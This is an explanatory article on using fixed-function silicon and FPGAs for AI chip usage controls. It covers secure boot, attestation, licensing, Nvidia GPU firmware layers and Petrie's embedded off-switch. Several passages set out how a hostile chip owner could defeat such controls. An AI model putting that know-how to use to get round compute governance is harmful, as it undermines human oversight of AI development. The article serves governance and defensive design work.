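# Fixed-Function Silicon and FPGAs as a Base for AI Usage Controls on Chips

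## What are ASICs and FPGAs, and what would AI governance ask of them?

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a computer chip whose wiring is fixed during manufacture. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip containing generic logic that the buyer configures into a particular circuit and can usually reconfigure later. Data centres and telecom networks use both.

The difference matters to some proposals for governing artificial intelligence. Large AI models train and run on a few types of specialised chip, and some researchers want those chips to enforce rules, for example by reporting how their owners use them or by working only with permission. Such functions are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Chips appeal to these researchers partly because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. O'Gara, Kulp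 and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

An owner who can rewrite the circuit that carries out a usage control, or the software on that circuit, can remove the control. This makes a circuit that nobody can rewrite appealing.

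### Wiring from masks and wiring from a file

A factory builds a chip in layers, using light to print each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer from a plate called a mask. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the metal wires that connect them. All chips made from one set of masks have the same pattern, so changing a single connection means paying for new masks and making new chips. Designers therefore test heavily before ordering masks. *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs* (Mencer, Allison and colleagues, 2020) reports that Intel, AMD and many other companies try out their designs on FPGAs first.

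An FPGA is also made with masks, but they print a generic grid of small logic blocks, with wires between the blocks and programmable switches to connect the wires. Millions of configuration bits control the blocks and switches (Boutros and Betz, 2023, *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture*). The basic block is a lookup table, a tiny memory that holds the output for every combination of inputs. A table with four inputs stores 2⁴ = 16 bits, one for each combination. If the only one is where all four inputs are on, the block is an AND gate, and if the bits are changed so that the only zero is where all four inputs are off, the same transistors become an OR gate. The file that holds all the configuration bits is called the bitstream. Most FPGAs keep these bits in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so a controller on the chip reloads the bitstream at each start, often from flash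 memory on the same board.

This flexibility makes FPGAs larger and slower than ASICs. Boutros and Betz cite measurements in which circuits built only from FPGA logic blocks took up on average 35 times the area of the equivalent ASIC and ran four times slower. For designs that also use the hard-wired blocks now common in FPGAs, the area is about nine times that of the ASIC. Some ASICs now include a patch of FPGA fabric for repairs in the field, so the two types of chip overlap.

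### A fixed chip can still run any program

A chip with fixed wiring can still change its behaviour if it runs programs. The graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip behind most AI training, is an ASIC that does this. Developers describe their training run in a software framework, and the GPU maker's drivers turn that description into machine instructions (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The same wiring can train a language model or simulate the weather, depending on the program.

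A fixed-function circuit is a narrower category. It performs one set task and runs no program. The H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia, contains dedicated circuitry that encrypts traffic between the GPU and its host computer. An FPGA can also hold a circuit that runs no program, but loading a new bitstream replaces that circuit. Whether a circuit runs a program is therefore separate from whether it can be replaced, and these two properties combine in four ways.

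| | Runs a program | Runs no program |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring set by masks (ASIC) | A GPU. New software changes what it does. | An encryption circuit inside a GPU. Only a new chip changes what it does. |
| Wiring set by a bitstream (FPGA) | A processor built out of FPGA logic. New software or a new bitstream changes it. | A signal filter in a mobile-phone base station. A new bitstream changes it. |

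A usage control described as "hardware-based" could belong in any of these cells. Manufacturing permanently fixes the behaviour only in the top right cell, and real AI chips combine that cell with the one to its left.

### What a chip checks when it starts

Firmware is low-level software that runs on processors inside a device, between the wiring and the software that users see. The maker of a home router, for example, can fix the router over the internet by updating its firmware. An AI accelerator typically has several pieces of firmware, in different components. Regulators could find firmware convenient because an update can add a usage rule to chips that customers already own, but anyone able to load a different version could load one without the rule.

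Designers deal with this by starting from something that no update can change. One option is mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's manufactured pattern. Old video-game cartridges stored their games this way. Mask ROM suits data that is the same in every chip, such as a public key, which checks signatures made with the matching private key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an off-switch proposal by the researcher James Petrie that uses this arrangement.

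Mask ROM cannot give each chip its own identity, because every chip made from the same masks holds the same data. Designers can instead use fuses and antifuses, which are on-chip bits that a manufacturer or the device itself can write once and nobody can reset. Nvidia writes keys into fuses on each H100 during manufacturing. Nintendo's Switch console blows fuses later, during some firmware updates, so that its owner cannot go back to an older version.

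A key in such a place can serve as part of a root of trust, the component that every later security check relies on and whose faults those checks will not catch. In many personal computers, a small security device called the trusted platform module plays this role. Many multiplayer games now use it to prevent cheating, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

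Secure boot uses the root of trust to check the signature on a device's firmware at start-up. The device runs only firmware that an approved party has signed. Personal computers commonly have this feature. It verifies who signed the firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws.

In attestation, a chip records what it is running and sends the record to someone outside the device. The chip signs the record with its private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the public key. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's H100 already has all the necessary features, from fused keys through secure boot to attestation reports. Nvidia built them for cloud customers who share machines and do not want to trust one another, or the cloud company, with their data.

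### Four things governance would want

O'Gara and colleagues describe four mechanisms in a paper that grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They do not present the list as complete, but it covers most of what other writers propose.

In verifiable training (making a model) and inference (using it), a chip issues signed statements about its work. The simplest statement gives the number of operations performed, which matters because regulators have set thresholds in operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act adds obligations above 10²⁵. It is harder to classify the work, for instance as AI or something else, and hardest to prove, without showing the regulator the model or the data, that a developer left out a certain dataset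 or ran a certain safety test.

Verifiable cluster configuration concerns which chips work together. Frontier training needs thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, and a developer could report accurately on some of them and omit the rest. The mechanism that verifies the configuration could also limit which chips, or how many, work together. In a "fixed set", chips communicate at full speed only within a predefined group. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and blocks connections beyond an authorised number, which a regulator could raise or lower.

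Location verification would help enforce export controls. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay before the reply arrives puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers narrows down the position. The scheme fails if the owner can read the chip's private key and load it onto another machine in a permitted country.

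Offline licensing makes a chip's full performance depend on a licence, a signed digital permission to do a set amount of work. A meter counts the work, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. The chip checks the signature on each licence using a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot alter. A device number ties the licence to one chip, and a serial number that only counts upwards prevents reuse. Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions of Intel chips, is a commercial precedent.

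Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and considers software-based location checks a near-term prospect, as well as attestation that builds on existing commercial features. On-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches still need research and development.

The four mechanisms need many of the same things from the silicon. They need a private key that the owner cannot read, a public key that the owner cannot replace, and a count that the owner cannot reduce. Some also need a limit that the owner cannot lift. But several must be able to change over time, because a regulator must be able to change the cap and rules will change with the technology. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in allowing for change. It proposes a separate monitoring processor that could require a firmware update at regular intervals,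 perhaps every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. It is hard to combine rules fixed in wiring with rules that change this often in one circuit.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users, for example by keeping a thief from reading a stolen phone or one cloud customer from reading another's data. A usage control, by contrast, may have to withstand the chip's own buyer, who could have a motive to break it and can open the chip unobserved in a private building. The buyer also has time to attempt this. Petrie and Aarne, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that accelerators stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation comes out.

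Existing security features are not designed to withstand a hostile owner. Many attestation schemes depend on trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas that protect code and data from the rest of the machine. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), users of current TEEs have to trust that people with physical access will not attack them. CNAS makes a similar point about commercial security features generally. Smart cards are a partial precedent, because their designers have long had to plan for hostile holders. But smart cards are small and use little power, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any protective shell around it must release a lot of heat and accommodate very fast data connections.

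The protection a chip needs depends on how hostile its owner is. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings in their CNAS report, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt them. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large resources and do not care whether they are discovered.

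Petrie and Aarne give examples for a similar classification of adversaries. They treat AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. A state under a treaty with verification is also a covert adversary, though it can assign hundreds of specialists to the effort. If the state decides to break the treaty publicly, it becomes an open adversary. The number of chips an adversary must compromise also varies. A spy seeking secret data may need to compromise only one device, while a state trying to escape licensing may have to modify thousands or millions.

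The word "tamper-proof" turns up often in this literature, and not always with the same meaning. O'Gara and colleagues offer working definitions:

- Tamper-proof: tampering is impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant: tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can afford, but not all of them.
- Tamper-evident: tampering may succeed, but an inspector can notice it afterwards quickly and cheaply.
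- Tamper-responsive (their own word is "tamper-respondent"): the device reacts when it detects tampering, for example by deleting its keys.

Even "tamper-proof", the strongest of these terms, means little until someone names the attackers the chip is meant to withstand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses to tampering that range from erasing sensitive information to permanent self-destruction. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could disable itself by blowing many of its own microscopic fuses.

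Tamper evidence deters only owners who care about being caught, and only if someone inspects the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider it sufficient for verifying what a developer has done, but for promises about future use they want a tamper response that disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rule. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for states, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating but cannot physically prevent it. That seems reasonable between governments that accept inspections, but it does little about a smuggled chip whose holder will never let an inspector in.

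Petrie's off-switch shows how fixed wiring might be used. He first proposed it as firmware that would use the security hardware already on AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check into thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. That removes software an owner might be able to replace. It is less clear whether unchangeable wiring would help protect a private key from an attacker who has the chip, or enforce a limit that must change when the law does.

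## How much of an AI chip is fixed once it has been made?

Nobody can change an ASIC's wiring after manufacture without physically altering the chip, but the wiring determines only part of what an AI chip does. A modern GPU also contains small processors that run firmware, memory that holds settings, and fuses that the factory writes after the wiring is finished. Some of these parts are as permanent as the wiring, while the chip's owner can change others with a single command.

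### Why people trust hardware more than software

In *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?*, Zhao and Lie (2020) examine the common belief that a security function is safer in hardware. They attribute the advantage to immutability and privilege.

Immutability is a function's resistance to changes to its original design. An attacker can alter a program by changing bits in memory, sometimes remotely, but altering a circuit requires reaching the device and physically modifying it, which is more likely to leave traces. Privilege is a component's ability to observe and control another component. For example, a processor can stop a program or read its data, but the program has no such power over the processor's wiring.

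Circuits also tend to do little beyond their task, because unused transistors cost money. This limits what an attacker gains by corrupting a circuit. In Zhao and Lie's example, an attacker might turn a hardware switch from off to on but could not reprogram it into something else. By contrast, software runs on a general-purpose processor, so an attacker who takes over one program may be able to run any other.

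The paper compares hardware, firmware and software. Only hardware is immutable, and it also ranks highest for privilege and efficiency, followed by firmware and then software. Hardware costs the most because every device needs its own copy of the circuit, while copying code costs almost nothing.

Firmware does not come first in any of these rankings, and Zhao and Lie ask why anyone uses it. Part of their answer is that manufacturers can sell cheap and expensive versions of a product that work with the same software, using firmware in one version and a dedicated circuit in the other. Manufacturers can also fix firmware or add features to it after the sale.

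### Firmwarization

Zhao and Lie use "firmwarization" to describe the spread of firmware into what buyers think of as hardware. The masks are still permanent, but a program now does what the wiring used to do. A device built for one purpose therefore contains a general-purpose processor, which an attacker can put to other uses. In 2009 a researcher turned an Apple keyboard into a keystroke logger using only software. Zhao and Lie also cite a 2014 investigation of 52 families of USB chips, which found that only one had any defence against malicious firmware.

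Those were cheap devices that mostly did not check signatures. Intel's Management Engine, a separate small computer inside PC chipsets, is closer to an AI chip because Intel restricts it to Intel's own firmware. Even so, weaknesses disclosed in 2017 may have existed since 2008, and an attacker who exploited them could control a PC remotely, regardless of its operating system's protections. Firmwarization had made this layer changeable but left it in control of everything above it.

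Zhao and Lie still do not recommend returning to pure circuits. One variant of Spectre, a family of processor flaws, is in the hardware logic, so no firmware update can repair it. They conclude that the benefits of firmware may well outweigh the risks, and that firmware makers should treat it with the same suspicion as software.

That conclusion fits ordinary computers, whose makers and owners both want flaws repaired, but the owner of a chip with a usage control may prefer to keep the flaw. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) warns that one faulty release could leave a control vulnerable indefinitely on any chip whose owner never installs the fix.

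### The small processors inside an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia's GPUs are a clear case of firmwarization. Each Nvidia chip typically contains 10 to 40 small processors built to the open RISC-V standard, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), which summarises a talk by an Nvidia vice president. These processors handle jobs such as power management, security and links between chips, while separate cores do the AI arithmetic. RISC-V International gives the range for Nvidia's products generally, without breaking it down by model, and does not say how many of the processors run code that Nvidia can update.

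At least one of these processors, the GPU System Processor (GSP), runs a program that can be changed after the chip is made. It has the widest reach of them because it manages the rest of the GPU. Without the GSP, the driver on the host computer sets the GPU's control registers one by one. With it, the driver sends a general command and the GSP works out the register settings. RISC-V International describes the GSP as having full access to everything in the GPU. Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, part of a driver manual, explains that the GSP's program comes in files distributed with the driver, so a new driver release can change it.

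Two more of these processors matter for security on the H100. Nvidia publishes few details about them, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) infers their roles from patents, talks and intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and controls what else may run. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles encrypted data, and the patents suggest that it also handles attestation.

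The H100 starts in stages, and each stage checks the next:

1. The FSP runs start-up code from a read-only memory inside the GPU. Nobody can update this code.
2. That code checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
3. The FSP checks and starts a small program for the GSP, which Nvidia calls the "First Mutable Code".
4. The small program checks the main GSP firmware and starts it.

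Only the first-stage code is permanent. It determines which programs may run, and replaceable programs do almost everything after that.

Anyone without Nvidia's signing key faces a serious obstacle to replacing the firmware on its GPUs. According to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), secure boot rejects firmware without Nvidia's signature, and the GPU's hardware blocks changes to the firmware from the time it loads until the next reset. But Zhao and Lie point out that firmware needs working memory while it runs, even if its code is in permanent storage, and a bug can let an attacker corrupt that memory.

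Old firmware poses a separate problem because its signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the firmware. Nvidia's documentation for its car computers describes a remedy called rollback protection, in which the chip compares the firmware's version with a minimum stored in fuses and rejects anything older. On those computers, Nvidia burns the fuses on its production line, and software cannot program them. The H100 also has rollback protection, according to a product brief that Petrie quotes. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that servers of that generation that use Nvidia's security modes have no supported way to downgrade from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

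The chip's identity is more permanent than its firmware. In the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, the private key fused into the chip is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. The recipient can detect altered firmware by comparing the measurements in the report with Nvidia's list of approved values, but the report does not prevent the alteration.

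Newer generations keep this arrangement. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same start-up sequence for Blackwell as for the H100's generation. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, so Nvidia seems to be moving duties between processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists hardware-rooted attestation for the later Rubin generation.

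The server around the GPU contains more changeable parts. For its GB200 systems, Nvidia ships one signed bundle that updates the GPUs, a programmable logic device (a small relative of the FPGA) and the external root of trust. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.1* release notes for the DGX B200 server list an update time of 40 seconds for one such root of trust. A component called a root of trust may therefore run replaceable firmware itself.

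### Who can change each layer

The table below runs from the most permanent layer to the least. "After sale" assumes that nobody physically alters the chip.

| Layer | Example on an Nvidia data-centre GPU | Who can change it after sale | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired logic | Arithmetic and encryption circuits | Nobody | Nvidia can only make different chips from new masks |
| Mask ROM or similar permanent memory | The FSP's start-up code | Nobody | As above |
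| Fuses | Identity key, minimum firmware version | Nobody for bits already written; sometimes the device itself for unused ones | Each bit changes once, in one direction |
| Keys stored elsewhere | Session keys; a public key inside a firmware file | The chip and driver, for session keys; Nvidia, for keys in firmware | A new session; a new signed release |
| Stored settings | Security mode, configuration of links between GPUs | Whoever administers the server | A management command, usually followed by a restart |
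| Signed firmware | The GSP's program | Nvidia writes and signs it; the owner decides when to install it | An update no older than the fused minimum |
| Driver | Nvidia's software on the host computer | The owner | Editing or replacing it |
| Workload | A training run | Any user | Running another program |

The Linux kernel documentation describes stored settings, called "knobs", that a management interface can change without a firmware update. One knob controls the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. A cap on cluster size that relied on this knob would be only as secure as the rules about who may change the setting.

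Drivers give even less assurance. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver, and Gu and colleagues modified that part to observe how the GPU started. An owner can modify it too, so a usage rule in the driver works only if the owner cooperates or a lower layer rejects altered drivers.

Petrie and Aarne consider the signature check a security advantage of firmware over such software. They add that firmware can run on the AI chip itself, where signals are harder to tamper with.

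### What a usage control inherits from the layers around it

No hacker, software update or compromised administrator can rewrite a circuit remotely. This is an advantage for governance because a software attack is easy to copy, while an attack that requires someone to open each chip is far harder to repeat on thousands of chips. Petrie considers cheap attacks that work at that scale the most important ones to prevent.

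A usage control measures something, compares the measurement with what the rules allow, and then acts on the result. If any of these steps depends on a changeable layer, anyone who can change that layer may be able to defeat the control, even if the other steps are permanent.

The meter in Petrie's firmware-based version of offline licensing counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie estimated that chipmakers could deliver the whole design within a year, including to chips already sold, while a sturdier hardware version would take two to four years and reach only new chips. He also expected the firmware version to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

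If a chipmaker moved only the signature check in this design into fixed wiring, the check would still need the regulator's public key, which Petrie places in the firmware file. Anyone who can sign firmware could then substitute another key, and the circuit would accept licences from the wrong party. Petrie recognises that someone might steal the manufacturer's signing key or recruit an employee. Putting the regulator's key in mask ROM would prevent the substitution, but the regulator could then never replace the key on chips already made.

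To stop owners from reusing licences, Petrie suggests recording each used licence in a chip's spare fuses. He guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which would limit the number of licences it could accept in its lifetime. Each licence would then have to cover more work, and the regulator would have fewer chances to refuse a renewal.

Measurement is a harder problem. The H100 already has performance counters for quantities such as arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between GPUs. Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest way to meter usage on the chip, but also the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. If someone can falsify the count, the circuit that checks it is of little use, even if nobody can alter that circuit.

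The counters also conflict with confidential computing, another feature that governance proposals rely on. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the counters in the GPU's full confidential-computing mode because they could reveal what a customer is running. A separate developer mode turns them back on. A regulator who wanted attested reports from a chip in full confidential mode therefore could not also use the counters to meter it, unless Nvidia changed the design.

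The final step is to stop the chip. If the circuit detects an expired licence and signals the GSP to do this, the GSP's firmware has to carry out the request. Petrie lists a disabled halting mechanism among the ways his design could fail, along with use of the chip in ways that avoid the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the block into the circuits that do the computation, so that this step doesn't rely on firmware.

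How much these dependencies matter depends on whom the control is meant to restrain. A firmware-based control may hold well against a company that cannot sign firmware and has found no flaw in it, at least until someone attacks the chip physically. It offers much less protection against the manufacturer, or a government able to compel the manufacturer, since either could lift the rule with a signed update. This may be acceptable for export controls, because the government that sets the rule usually has authority over the chipmaker. Two rival states under a treaty would have more reason to worry. Each would want assurance that the other's chipmaker could not secretly exempt its own side, but Petrie and Aarne note that auditors may struggle to verify firmware on a proprietary chip.

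## What would a usage control built from fixed circuits look like?

Ansari considers James Petrie's off-switch the most detailed public design for a control of this kind. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip with thousands of security blocks. Each block measures use, compares it with what the owner has permission for, and stops the logic it controls when the permission runs out, with no firmware involved in the decision.

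The blocks act as a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A chip that needs regular permission will stop when that permission no longer arrives.

### How a security block works

Each block repeats the same cycle:

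1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic that the block controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, known as a nonce, with a small random-number generator of its own.
3. Other circuitry collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner would probably pass them to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to produce a signed licence for each nonce.
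5. The block checks that the licence matches its nonce and that the signature fits the authoriser's public key, which is in mask ROM.
6. If the licence passes, the block raises its allowance by a specified amount.
7. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the logic stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce keeps an owner from using the same licence twice. An old licence would work again only if a block drew a number that the authoriser had already signed. Petrie estimates the chance of this by assuming a million chips whose blocks each receive two licences a day for five years. He arrives at 36 trillion licences, against 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible nonces, so a new nonce has roughly a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one. His formula lists 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give only 3.65 trillion licences, while the figure of 36 trillion fits 10,000 blocks. The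 smaller total would make a match even less likely.

An owner cannot ignore the blocks, because each one performs a task the chip needs. One block might do some of the chip's addition, and another might route data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. A fault in any part of the chip spoils the computation, so an attacker would have to get around most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

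The circuitry that carries nonces and licences needs less protection. Petrie suggests that small processors like those already on Nvidia's chips could carry them. Someone who altered the processors' firmware could block or delay licences, which would stop the chip, but could not produce a valid licence without the authoriser's private key.

### Why there is no secret on the chip to steal

With a well-chosen signature scheme, an ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time. Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a common scheme of this type.

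The block only checks signatures, so it needs only the public key, which the authoriser could safely publish. An attacker who imaged every layer of the chip could read out that key but not the private key, which never leaves the authoriser. Attestation and location checks lack this advantage, because a chip that signs statements must hold its own private key.

Petrie prefers mask ROM to antifuses for the public key because someone writing antifuses after manufacture could enter the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. An attacker might still try to alter the key or bypass the check, so the circuit needs protection from physical changes even though it contains nothing confidential.

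Because the block holds no secret, it can check a permission but cannot prove anything to an outsider. A random number does not show which chip it came from, so the authoriser needs other information, such as ownership records or inspections, to know whose chips it is licensing. Petrie suggests that later versions could keep a log in which each block attests to the computations it has allowed. The blocks would need private keys to sign that log.

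Petrie also sketches other types of block to include alongside the main one, in case an attacker finds a weakness in it:

- One type replaces the random number with a block identifier and a running count, stored in antifuses. About 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.
- Another type shares a 256-bit secret key with the authoriser and does not use public-key cryptography.
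- A third type uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen by the block at random. After about 100 licences over five years, up to half of the bits would have been exposed. Petrie estimates that guessing a licence would then take about a year, at one attempt per second.

The second and third types leave secrets on the chip. Petrie would make each secret unique, so that reading the secret in one block would not unlock the others.

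### How much space the blocks need

The signature check takes up most of a block. Petrie cites a compact ECDSA circuit with about 9,000 gates, the small groups of transistors that perform basic logic. At four transistors per gate this comes to 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator needs fewer than 100 gates. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the sum is:

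- one block: 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.00005% of the chip
- 10,000 blocks: 10,000 × 0.00005% = 0.5% of the chip

This estimate treats a share of the transistors as a share of the area, which is only roughly right, and it leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. But even if it is several times too low, the blocks would not take up a large part of the chip.

Placing the blocks may be harder than finding enough area for them, because signals in a fast chip have to arrive on time and an extra circuit in their path can delay them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting blocks where signals have time to spare, but acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical design. Chip designers routinely add ready-made circuits from other companies, so the task is familiar, but it would still take substantial work from the leading AI chip companies.

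The blocks also have to send data out of the chip, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes of nonces. That is close to the 16 kilobytes that 1,000 blocks would produce at 16 bytes per nonce, while 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny for a data centre. But some operators keep their machines disconnected from outside networks for security, and Petrie expects they may object to sending out any data at all.

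### How the policy can change while the circuit stays the same

The circuit enforces one permanent rule: the chip works only with recent approval from whoever holds the private key. The key holder decides when to give approval and can change its criteria at any time.

A government could start by licensing every registered data centre, later license only those that admit inspectors, and then refuse a company that has broken the law. Each change affects which licences the government signs, and none requires a new chip or a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement for licences enforced by firmware, in which renewal depends on auditors receiving evidence that recent use followed the rules.

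*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed AI agents, explicitly makes the same split. A slow process outside the device decides whether to approve an agent and signs a licence with a computing budget. A fast process on the chip then meters each use against that budget without needing a connection. The chip also enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed. People still have to judge whether an agent has caused harm, because the hardware cannot.

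In that proposal, as in Petrie's off-switch, whoever controls the signing key has governing authority. The circuit does not require the authoriser to be fair or consistent, or to explain a refusal, so it gives the chip's owner no assurance that the policy will stay reasonable.

A new policy also takes time to reach the chips, because the authoriser cannot take back an allowance it has already granted. Shorter licences would make the authoriser's decisions take effect sooner, but leave less time to restore a broken connection before chips stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow for network failures. But the allowance is measured in operations, so a chip that stays on but idle keeps what it has. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could save up usage this way when a meter counts cycles, and suggest requiring usage reports.

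### Rules that an on-off switch cannot express

A security block counts the operations that pass through it but has no information about their purpose, so its allowance falls the same way whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model. Even a view of the whole chip might not distinguish these uses. Petrie and Aarne note that one accelerator in a large cluster may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of AI.

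Many proposed rules depend on this missing information. Petrie and colleagues discuss requiring a standard safety evaluation during any sufficiently large training run, and letting a finished model run only on approved devices. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who came up with the flexHEG concept, adds the example of special checks for training that uses biological sequences.

An authoriser could make such rules a condition of the next licence. But the off-switch would not detect a violation, and the run could continue until the current allowance ran out. The authoriser would need evidence from another source, such as an audit, and could respond only after the violation. Petrie raises the possibility of licences that permit only specific model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or approved workloads, but leaves this to future work. A fixed circuit that enforced such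 licences would need a definition of an approved workload that still made sense years after manufacture.

Fixed circuits could do more than switch a chip on or off. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow a chip by restricting its memory system. They tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. Cutting the shared on-chip cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when a language model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was writing an answer. Making the same cache eight times slower roughly reversed this pattern. A fixed control could therefore slow one phase of a model's work more than another, but it could not detect what the model was being used for.

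Ma and Forzani estimate that their circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each storing one bit. They leave another system to decide when to slow the chip, and mention signed commands like those Petrie proposes as one way to deliver the decision.

### The Guarantee Processor, which runs updateable rules

The flexHEG reports of 2025 assume the opposite, that nobody can choose the right rules in advance. They propose a separate monitoring processor, the Guarantee Processor, which runs the rules as software inside an enclosure designed to reveal or respond to tampering. The processor could be part of the AI chip or a component added next to it. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for stronger guarantees, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through a component that the Guarantee Processor can inspect and control.

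Petrie and Aarne propose a method for counting the operations behind a trained model without counting any twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each device kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. In the proposed system, each device keeps a separate entry for every device that contributed and attaches this log to the data it sends. The first device can then exclude the 2,000 operations it has already counted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

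A security block could not do this, because it keeps one count and has no record of where data came from. But the Guarantee Processor needs far more computing power than a security block. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about as much as one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing units, so that it can spot-check the accelerator's work by repeating some of it.

Updates to the rules would need signatures from a minimum number of named parties, such as three out of five. A change to the whole system might require a large majority, while a smaller group could adjust a number within a set range. Petrie and colleagues leave open who these parties should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. An update could also change who approves later updates. Dalrymple wants this so that an arrangement started by one country could later include others without new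 hardware. He also wants rule changes to be possible about every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency.

An owner who disliked a new rule might decline to install it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have each licence specify the oldest permitted version of the rules. The Guarantee Processor would block the chip if the installed rules were older than that or if no licence arrived in time.

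This much flexibility makes the design hard for the owner to trust, since a future update could impose almost anything. Dalrymple proposes letting an update permanently rule out certain later policies. He also wants assurance that no future firmware could be used to spy on the owner, and that no authority could block computations under an undisclosed policy. Petrie and Aarne discuss guaranteeing the owner a slower mode of operation that no authority could revoke. They warn that if someone found a security flaw in that mode, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. An updateable design with permanent guarantees can therefore have the same problem as mask ROM.

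### Licensing through firmware

In Petrie's 2024 firmware-based version of offline licensing, each licence grants a number of clock cycles. His example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

The owner could stockpile licences to use after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before granting new licences, the regulator should ask for proof that the old ones have been used. His later off-switch makes stockpiling harder, because the authoriser can sign only nonces that the blocks have already generated.

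Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licences but keep them out of licensing decisions because they have a conflict of interest. Chipmakers would still control the firmware that checks the licences. The off-switch removes that control over chips already made, because no update can alter a security block.

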